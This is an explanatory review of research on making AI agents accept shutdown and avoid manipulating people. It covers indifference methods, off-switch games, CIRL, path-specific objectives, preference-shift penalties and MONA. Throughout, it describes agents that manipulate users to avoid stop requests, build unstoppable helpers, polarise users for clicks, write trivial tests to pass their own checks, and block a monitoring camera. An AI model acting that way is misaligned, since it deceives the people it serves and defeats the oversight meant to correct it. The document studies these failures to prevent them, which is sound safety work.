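Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. In situations where she observes that continuing would be worse for her than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop and it does, so she gets the utility of shutdown. In all other situations, the policy is at least as good for her as shutdown. Her overall expected utility is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], her expected utility under shutdown, which is at least 0 because the policy is cautious.

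The guarantee applies only on average, so it permits manipulation that comes with benefits. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Corrigibility, which Nate Soares and others introduced in 2015, is broader. A corrigible agent also doesn't try to deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures. Shutdown instructability is easier to test for because its definition refers only to the agent's behavior and its consequences, not to the agent's intentions. But a test result holds only for the human in the test, since another might be easier to mislead.

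An agent could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Suppose a chatbot always manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests. She gets the outcome she wanted every time. Carey and Everitt call this policy shutdown aligned, meaning that the agent shuts down whenever it needs to. But if she changes her mind and wants above all to be obeyed, the chatbot will still do the opposite of what she asks.

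They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact. They also prove that a shutdown-aligned agent has to follow a vigilant human's requests if it is cautious, can always bring about its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down and remains uncertain about her values.

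### Compensating the agent for being stopped

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three early approaches to shutdown: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, making it act as if shutdown won't happen, and making it uncertain about its reward function. The learning algorithms that ignore interruptions take the second approach.

Utility indifference takes the first, by paying the agent for being stopped. Let R_N be its normal reward and R_S its reward for responding properly to a stop request. After a request, it receives R_S plus a payment

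f = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0]

Its expected reward is then

P(H=1) E[R_N | H=1] + P(H=0) (E[R_S | H=0] + f) = E[R_N | H=1]

The probability of a request has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

In the chatbot game, honest conduct is now worth 1 and manipulation 1.1, so the chatbot still manipulates and the user still averages −0.25. It manipulates only for the extra 0.1, and the missing requests are a side effect. The payment does change the chatbot's behavior if manipulation lowers the chatbot's reward by 0.1 instead of raising it by 0.1. An indifferent chatbot is then honest, because 1 is more than 0.9. The obedient chatbot without the payment still manipulates, because 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 is more than 0.5.

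An indifferent agent plans as if nobody will ever stop it. Suppose the chatbot can build a helper that adds 0.05 to its normal reward but can't be shut down, and that failing to shut down after a request carries a penalty of 10. Building the helper raises E[R_N | H = 1] to 1.05, and the payment f grows to cover the penalty, so the chatbot builds it. Soares and others pointed out this weakness in 2015. They also noted that such an agent need not maintain equipment used only during shutdown.

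Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, avoids both problems by maximising

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

The agent plans for both a world with a request and a world without one, and its actions can't change how much weight each gets. Building the helper is now worth 1.05 − 10 = −8.95 in total, so the chatbot doesn't build it. But it still manipulates, because doing so still gains it 0.1.

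Carey and Everitt prove that both methods produce an instructable policy under certain conditions, although utility indifference achieves only the weaker version. The most important condition, which the chatbot game violates, is that an agent with no interest in the request will leave the human vigilant.

Neither objective refers to what the user wants, so a wrong theory of her preferences doesn't make the agent less indifferent, but it can mislead the designers about whether an indifferent agent will leave her vigilant. In utility indifference, designers must also set the compensating reward correctly. If they fix it in advance at less than a session is worth to the agent, the agent gains by preventing requests, and if they set it too high, the agent gains by provoking requests.

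### Making the agent unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, models a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility but which doesn't know what that utility is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's three options: it can act, which is worth an unknown amount u; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action only if u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as much as either of the other options.

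With the chatbot game's payoffs, u is 1 or −3 with equal probability, so on average acting is worth −1, switching off 0 and waiting 0.5. The robot waits because the human knows u and it doesn't. If the robot were certain of u, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The advantage also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks u is 1 with probability 0.9, and that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 0.9(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.9 − 1.2e, while acting is worth 0.6. If e is above 1/4, the robot does better by ignoring her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a human who sends the robot a message and then decides according to a noisy version of her own utility.

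Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) applies the same idea to whole tasks. The agent learns the human's preferences from her behaviour while trying to satisfy them. A CIRL chatbot with an accurate model of the game doesn't manipulate users. If it did, only two thirds of those who let it continue would really want it to, so continuing would be worth 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3 and it would have to stop every time, whereas honest conduct is worth 0.5. Here the agent has no incentive to suppress requests, because it needs the information in them.

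An agent may still manipulate someone if it thinks it can work out afterwards what she wants. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a user wants the agent to stop, to do task 1 or to do task 2, all equally likely. Manipulating her shifts her answer one place along that list but adds 1 to the payoff whenever the agent does a task. Honest obedience averages 2/3. An agent that knows about the shift manipulates her, corrects for the shift and averages 4/3. If the agent is wrong about the direction of the shift, it works when she wants it to stop and stops when she wants task 2. By the printed payoffs this averages 0, though the paper gives −2/3.

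A simpler mistake can make a CIRL agent ignore a stop request. Suppose the chatbot believes that 90% of users want it to continue and that users press the wrong button 30% of the time. After a request to stop, it puts the probability that the user really wants it to continue at 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Continuing is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 0.75, so the chatbot continues. If users are in fact evenly divided and never press the wrong button, the users average −1, as they did with the original chatbot.

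*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in the reward function's parameters can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the chatbot game, programmers might leave out the possibility that a session harms the user. The chatbot would then interpret every request to stop as a user error, however many it received. This is a serious weakness because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on less, for example on one small verified module instead of a correct reward function and correct prior beliefs.

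### Making the three conditions compulsory

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm lets the agent maximise any reward, but only over policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If such a policy exists, the algorithm's output is shutdown instructable by definition. In the chatbot game, the vigilance condition rules out manipulation and the obedience condition rules out ignoring requests, which leaves the chatbot with a reward of 0.5.

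Even with these conditions, the chatbot would earn more reward by manipulating people, so preventing manipulation depends on applying the conditions correctly. If the chatbot's model wrongly implies that flattery never keeps anyone from asking it to stop, the vigilance condition permits flattery. Fewer people will then ask the chatbot to stop, although it will still do so when asked.

| Design | Manipulates? | Obeys? | User's average utility |
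|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for continuing | Yes | No | −1 |
| Reward for obeying added | Yes | Yes | −0.25 |
| Utility or causal indifference | Yes | Yes | −0.25 |
| CIRL, accurate model | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| CIRL, wrong about users' wishes and errors | Makes no difference | No | −1 |
| Three conditions, accurate model | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Three conditions, wrong about flattery | Yes | Yes | −0.25 |

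A more basic difficulty with the algorithm, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge, is that checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and a shutdown command is meant to protect people when the designers have got the function wrong. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human to keep her vigilant, or penalising large and irreversible effects to keep the agent cautious. But their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, though someone still has to define what shutting down means for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

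### Newer proposals and their critics

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. A designer might still find a reward function that works in a particular environment.

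Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. Most are familiar conditions on consistent choice, such as transitive preferences. The last is that the agent cares only about what results from its actions, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one to the outcome it expects with one. The obedient chatbot is one such agent, and manipulation cuts the probability of a request from 1/2 to 1/4.

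Thorstad points out that a preference can depend on a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. Such a preference explains obedience but isn't enough to prevent manipulation. The obedient chatbot also prefers to stop once the user asks it to, but it manipulates her before she can ask. Designers could instead reject the sixth assumption and make the agent dislike interfering. In the chatbot game, a penalty above 0.325 would be enough, provided the designers could recognise manipulation.

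Thornley rejects a different assumption, that the agent must prefer either running longer or stopping sooner. In his proposal, the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. It can prefer a good long session to a bad long one, but has no preference between a long session and a short one, so it won't give up reward to change how long it runs. Unlike utility indifference, this doesn't require a finely tuned compensating reward. In the chatbot game, however, the agent still manipulates, because manipulation gains it 0.1 in sessions that run on and loses it nothing in sessions that the user stops.

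Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that better evidence about when agents resist shutdown would help show whether that loss is justified. He also questions Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, since people might want an agent to encourage its shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

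*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects that Thornley's approach makes the agent treat a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose a command to stop fails one time in a million. An agent that ignores how likely each session length is might spend its last moments preparing for the session to continue instead of leaving its work in good order for the people who stopped it. The paper proposes a way to transform any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues the original goal. The method must be extended to ensure that any new agents it creates also accept shutdown.

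## Objectives that ignore gains made through a person's beliefs or preferences

An indifferent agent receives the same reward whether or not somebody asks it to stop. Designers can try to make an agent indifferent to a person's opinions in a similar way. Everitt and colleagues show how this could work for the recommender that polarises its user to get more clicks. The designers train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks.

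The user's changed opinion then has no path to the reward, so changing it doesn't increase the recommender's reward. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, because it can increase its reward by choosing posts that suit the user.

This approach works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, not what she would click after weeks of polarising posts. In the earlier example, a user with a moderate opinion clicked on a polarising post with probability 0.4, and one with a strong opinion did so with probability 0.8. If the training records come mostly from users an older recommender had already polarised, the model predicts about 0.8 for everyone. The new recommender then shows polarising posts to moderate users too. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on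 its own.

Such predictions are hard to check. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a person may have a preference between any two responses from a language model, but the data include only their preference between the pair they saw. Likewise, a polarised user's records don't show what she would have clicked if her opinion had stayed moderate.

An accurate model can also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A recommender that relies on her old preferences would keep showing her very little political content. Updating the model from her recent clicks would fix this, but those clicks also reflect any influence the recommender has had on her.

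### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea into a general method. They divide the agent's environment into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A variable is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example.

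A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The agent may be able to disable any penalty they write. Rewarding the variable may be illegal, as with an asset price that a trading agent could manipulate. Or the designers may want to leave it to another system, such as one that evaluates the agent's performance. Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward function isn't enough to protect it. The recommender's reward function counts only clicks, but opinions affect clicks, so the recommender can still gain by changing opinions.

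The method counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and ignores the others. Let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action. Let Z_ā be the values that the delicate variables would take after the default action. The path-specific objective for a is

E_π[U_{a, Z_ā}] − E_π[U_ā]

where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow later. The first term is the utility the agent would get if it took action a but the delicate variables developed as they would have after ā. The second term is the same for every a, so training can leave it out.

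In the recommender example, if the neutral post is the default and the user's opinion is the delicate variable, the objective scores every post as if the opinion were moderate, because the neutral post leaves it moderate. The neutral post scores 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4, so the agent chooses the neutral post, and the real chance of a click falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues expect such losses because the reward function never covered everything the designers cared about.

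The objective in effect deletes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the robust variables that those actions affect. That leaves no path from an action to Z, so by the graphical criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

To train an agent this way, the designers have to estimate Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

- A policy baseline simulates a default policy that the designers trust and records how the delicate variables develop under it.
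- A state baseline uses a rule for how those variables usually change, such as a slow drift towards a user's favourite topic.
- A fixed-state baseline holds them at a recorded value.

A simulator then plays out each candidate action, overwrites the delicate variables with their baseline values and computes the reward. The agent learns from this reward instead of the real one. The baseline must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly, because such dependence would restore the path.

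Real users can't replace the simulator if effects build up over several steps. Suppose a good post makes a user visit more often, and the extra visits both lead to more clicks and change her opinions. The objective should include the clicks from extra visits but exclude the effect of her changed opinions. Calculating it therefore requires knowing how much she would click if she made the extra visits but her opinions developed as they would have without them. No experiment can create that situation, but a simulator can run the same user with and without the extra visits and combine the results.

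Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs fit this scheme. Rewarding predicted clicks and judging plans by the current reward function both use a fixed-state baseline. Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own.

### A blocked path and a drifting audience

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on a small problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path, so it values the short way at nothing and takes the long way. If we subtract 11 for the harm of pushing someone, the ordinary agent's true score is −1 and the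 other agent's is 1.

The second agent still responds to what has actually happened. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act randomly a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short route. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushing.

Farquhar and colleagues' larger test used a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Several neural networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection creates an incentive to change users' preferences, because a network that has made its users more predictable gets a better score later. The researchers therefore calculated the selection score as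 if preferences had followed a baseline.

Across 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Users' loyalty to the service, which the researchers had not classed as delicate, changed about as much as before. An older remedy, which moves networks between groups of users so that no network benefits from changes it caused, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

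The simulated users' preferences drifted under every method. Even random recommendations changed them, because these users come to like anything they see. Accurate recommendations changed preferences faster because they showed users the same topics more often. The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing preferences, but the networks still changed them by recommending accurately.

### Influence that no longer pays

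Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove.

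Suppose the recommender can also choose a sensational post, which has a 0.55 chance of a click whatever the user's opinion and makes her opinion strong. With her opinion held at moderate, the sensational post scores 0.55, the neutral post 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4. The recommender therefore picks the sensational post, and her opinion becomes strong, just as it did under the ordinary objective. The recommender has no control incentive on her opinion, though it still has what Carey calls an impact incentive.

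The next round may be worse if the designers reset a fixed-state baseline before each decision, because the objective then holds her opinion at strong. With a strong opinion, the polarising post scores 0.8, the sensational post 0.55 and the neutral post 0.3, so the agent shows her polarising posts from then on. It is like the agent that finds the person already in the river. Holding her opinion at its original value would prevent this, but would also bring back the out-of-date model that Kasirzadeh and Evans object to.

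An objective that ignores the gains from an effect also ignores the losses from it. Suppose only the neutral and sensational posts are available. Users with strong opinions distrust the service, so the sensational post's real chance of a click is 0.2. An ordinary recommender chooses the neutral post, whose chance is 0.5. The path-specific objective still scores the sensational post at 0.55, as if the user's opinion were moderate, so the redesigned agent chooses that post and does harm that the ordinary agent would have avoided.

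### Penalising shifts in preferences

A penalty can address side effects as well as deliberate influence, depending on what it measures. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. They make these predictions with a model trained on records of what users saw and chose.

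"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" names two "safe" courses that preferences could take, rather than trying to define a bad change. In one, preferences stay where they started. In the other, they develop as they would under random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender. The penalised objective adds three scores for the content that users choose: its value under their actual preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

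Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices become more predictable when they hold certain preferences, so a recommender gains by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated users' histories. A short-sighted recommender maximises the score at each step, and a long-term one maximises the total.

| Content judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
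|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement from content that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced the recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its rise shows that training worked, but not necessarily that users were better off. Plots of users' preferences are better evidence, and they show smaller shifts under the penalised long-term recommender.

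These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. Training on the learned model of them worked nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52 for the penalised recommender and 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model could overestimate the sum, putting it at 8.91 for the unpenalised recommender in the table when the true value was 6.33.

The penalised objective is closer to a compromise between ordinary reward and a path-specific objective, and it doesn't directly measure how far preferences move. If the weights are equal and both safe courses leave the user's opinion moderate, the neutral post scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, the polarising post scores 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the sensational post scores highest at 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. Without the sensational post, the polarising post would beat the neutral one unless the two safe scores together had more than three times the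 weight of actual clicks.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more direct limit. It compares a person's preferences with those they would have developed under a baseline policy, and sets a maximum shift for any single step and a budget for the total. The recommender can't show the polarising or the sensational post if it would harden someone's opinion beyond either limit, whatever the reason for choosing it. The same limits could stop a tutor from giving a student a love of mathematics. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which according to *Constructive Alignment* depends on cultural and developmental context.

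### Do recommenders learn to change their users?

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. Their causal diagram adds the user's hidden opinions to an ordinary Markov decision process, much as the diagram of the report-writing agent added the reader's beliefs.

They argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't transfer to this problem because those remedies assume that the hidden quantity the agent learns about doesn't affect later events in the environment. A user's opinions always do, because the recommender's record of recent clicks depends on them. Farquhar and colleagues' method allows for this, since their diagrams let delicate variables affect robust ones.

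Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs in at least one state from the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition gives a clear test for simulations, but it can also flag a harmless recommender. For example, a recommender that avoids a sensational post to keep its users' trust would fail the test, because it would show the post if users' opinions never changed.

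In their experiment, a standard Q-learning algorithm recommended 30 posts to each of five simulated users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.1. Each post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

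With left-wing users, the algorithm learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked but which polarised them. It then showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what they liked. It used the same phases with four types of user not included in the training.

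A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the best results. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training runs repeatedly arrived at the manipulative strategy even though others earned about as much. The similar rewards also suggest that a platform might avoid deliberate manipulation while giving up little reward, at least in this simulation. The crude policy still influences users, since its random phase includes some polarising posts.

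The researchers wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. The experiment therefore shows that a common algorithm can find and exploit such a weakness, but it doesn't measure how many real people have it. Real users may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences, and analyses how different ways of ignoring them affect users' opinions in the short and long term. A baseline estimated from trusting users could be wrong for these users.

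### Which preferences should count?

Using a person's original preferences as the standard assumes that those preferences deserve protection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It replaces the single reward function of a Markov decision process with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ.

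In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one +100. If the agent maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment, converting him breaks even after two steps and yields a net gain from the third. No policy is best for both the original and the converted Bob, because the first would want the agent never to do this and the second would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so one can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob should count.

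They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to better preferences |
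| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows influence that pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

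Path-specific objectives belong in the natural-shifts row. Carroll and colleagues place the usual way of training language models on human ratings near final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them. A model can then gain by flattering them or hiding information. Optimizing only one step ahead removes some incentives. For example, *MONA* (2025) proves that a one-step design with human approval has no control incentive on later states. But a one-step recommender can still gain from clickbait, which earns reward immediately even if users later lose trust in the recommender.

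A person's initial preferences can be a poor standard for an agent to serve. A therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie has at the start may encourage unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is one.

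Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with inaction. Like Carey's impact incentive, this definition covers side effects. The path-specific recommender that picks the sensational post therefore has an incentive to influence its user under this definition, although it gains nothing from the influence.

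*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) studies the influence of users on language models, rather than the reverse. In its tests, a user disagrees with the model, and the stated reliability of the user's source determines whether the disagreement is evidence or mere pressure. The method adjusts the model's internal activity towards what it would have reported without the pressure, while leaving it free to respond to evidence. Labelling each disagreement in advance makes it easier to separate good influence from bad, but nobody can label the influences on a person's preferences so neatly.

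Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, an objective meant to avoid the need for such labels. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The agent then chooses a qualifying policy that no other can improve on under one set of preferences without doing worse under another. It could still teach or persuade the person, provided the person would not object under any of those preferences. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should ask whether to build the system at all when this happens.

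Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, which is also a problem when measuring the harm done by manipulation. They also suggest letting people state preferences about how their own preferences change. The influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* is one such preference, and a student who wants to come to love mathematics could ask for a larger budget.

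## Rewarding one step at a time with human approval

Designers who use a path-specific objective must decide in advance which variables are delicate, but they don't have to do this if they shorten the agent's horizon instead. If training credits an agent only with the reward of its current step, the agent gains nothing from changing a person's opinions, a camera or the software that scores it in order to earn more reward later. But it also has no reason to do useful preparation, because the reward for that comes later too.

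Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and others at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) in 2025 to try to restore that reason. Training stays short-sighted, but at each step the overseer adds reward for actions she expects to be useful later. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to her.

*MONA* distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake. Multi-step hacking needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately, such as blocking a camera and then doing what the camera would have caught. The MONA method is meant to prevent only multi-step hacking. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as she sees no reason to approve its first step.

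### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr′ + γ²r″ + …]

where r′ and r″ are the rewards of the next two steps. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the approval reward r_A:

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

In the earlier flattery example, honest work scored 7 a round, while a round of flattery scored 0 but raised every later score by 1. Suppose a round of research has the same effect on the scores, and each works only once. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary agent does best by spending one round on each before it starts writing, for a return of 0.9² × 9/(1 − 0.9) = 72.9. Doing only one returns 72, and doing neither returns 70. An agent that counts only the current round does neither, because writing scores 7 in that round while flattery and research each score 0.

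Now suppose the overseer gives the round of research 8 points of approval, because she can see how it will improve later reports, and gives flattery none. The agent does the research and then writes. Even if it can predict that flattery would raise its scores in later rounds, training never rewards flattery for those extra points.

The overseer can put a lot of effort into deciding how to rate an action. She could use a model trained on human ratings, or commission a research project that takes far longer than the agent's task. She can also ask the agent to explain the action before she rates it, although this gives the agent another opportunity to mislead her. But she must not base her rating on what the action turned out to cause.

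### Proving that later steps don't matter

Let sᵢ be the state that follows action aᵢ, rᵢ the immediate reward, and T the last step. According to the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has control incentives on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T. A MONA agent has control incentives only on sᵢ, rᵢ and the approval reward for step i.

The proof applies the criterion for instrumental control incentives, which looks for a directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility node. In ordinary training, every reward from step i onwards is a utility node. For any later step j, the graph contains the path

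aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so both sⱼ and rⱼ meet the criterion.

In MONA, the only utility nodes for aᵢ are rᵢ and the approval reward for step i. The path aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ and a similar path to the approval reward produce the three incentives in the theorem. The action still affects later states and, through them, later rewards, but those rewards are no longer utility nodes. Since no arrow runs from a later step back to an earlier one, a path that enters a later state never reaches a utility node. There is therefore no control incentive on that state or the rewards that follow it.

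The criterion shows only which incentives a graph admits, so an ordinary agent in a particular environment might have nothing to gain from some later state. The theorem's other half, which covers MONA, has no such exceptions.

But this analysis holds only if the graph is right. The graph has no arrow from later states to the approval reward, which is correct only if the overseer gives the reward without waiting to see what happens. It also has aᵢ as the only decision, so training must judge each action by its own step. In the three-round report diagram, analysing one action at a time missed an incentive that appeared when training selected whole policies.

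### An agent that writes its own tests

The DeepMind researchers trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. In the first step, the agent writes ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output correct code should produce. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the whole problem. In the second step, the agent writes the code. Its main reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, with a small penalty for length.

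Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training credited the tests with both the rating and the later reward for the code, while MONA credited them only with the rating.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests that almost any code could pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it usually repeated one test and wrote code that always returned the same value.

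Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents' code did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The MONA agents also tried hacking strategies during training, but training didn't reinforce those strategies because an easy test earned no better rating than a demanding one.

The experiment has only two steps, and another language model took the overseer's place. The researchers also told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini otherwise solved these problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this prompt subtly affected what the agent explored and learned. The result is good evidence that a later reward can corrupt an earlier step, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen with an ordinary prompt.

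### Blocking the camera

A gridworld called Camera Dropbox allows longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four board can push two boxes towards a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera at the other end of the bottom row monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps.

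The designers want one box in the hole. But the agent can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in. For example, if the intended behaviour takes 10 steps, it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and if the hack takes 25 steps, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

To build the approval reward, the researchers found the best policy under a reward function that penalises the second box. They then rated each action by how well this policy could do afterwards. To imitate an overseer with poor foresight, they added random noise to the ratings. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary training.

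With exact approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 learned the intended behaviour. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. Noise in the approval made agents with short horizons worse at the task, so doing it well required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

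In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could therefore choose a horizon just below it. In practice nobody knows that length, so the researchers recommend a conservative guess.

The theorem also covers only a horizon of one step. With a longer horizon, the agent chooses its next action partly based on rewards beyond the current action's horizon, and that next action affects the rewards within the current horizon. Looking further ahead can also bring less reward. In a small decision problem the researchers give, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

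A training method might seem safe only because the agent never happens to try the hack. To check this, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

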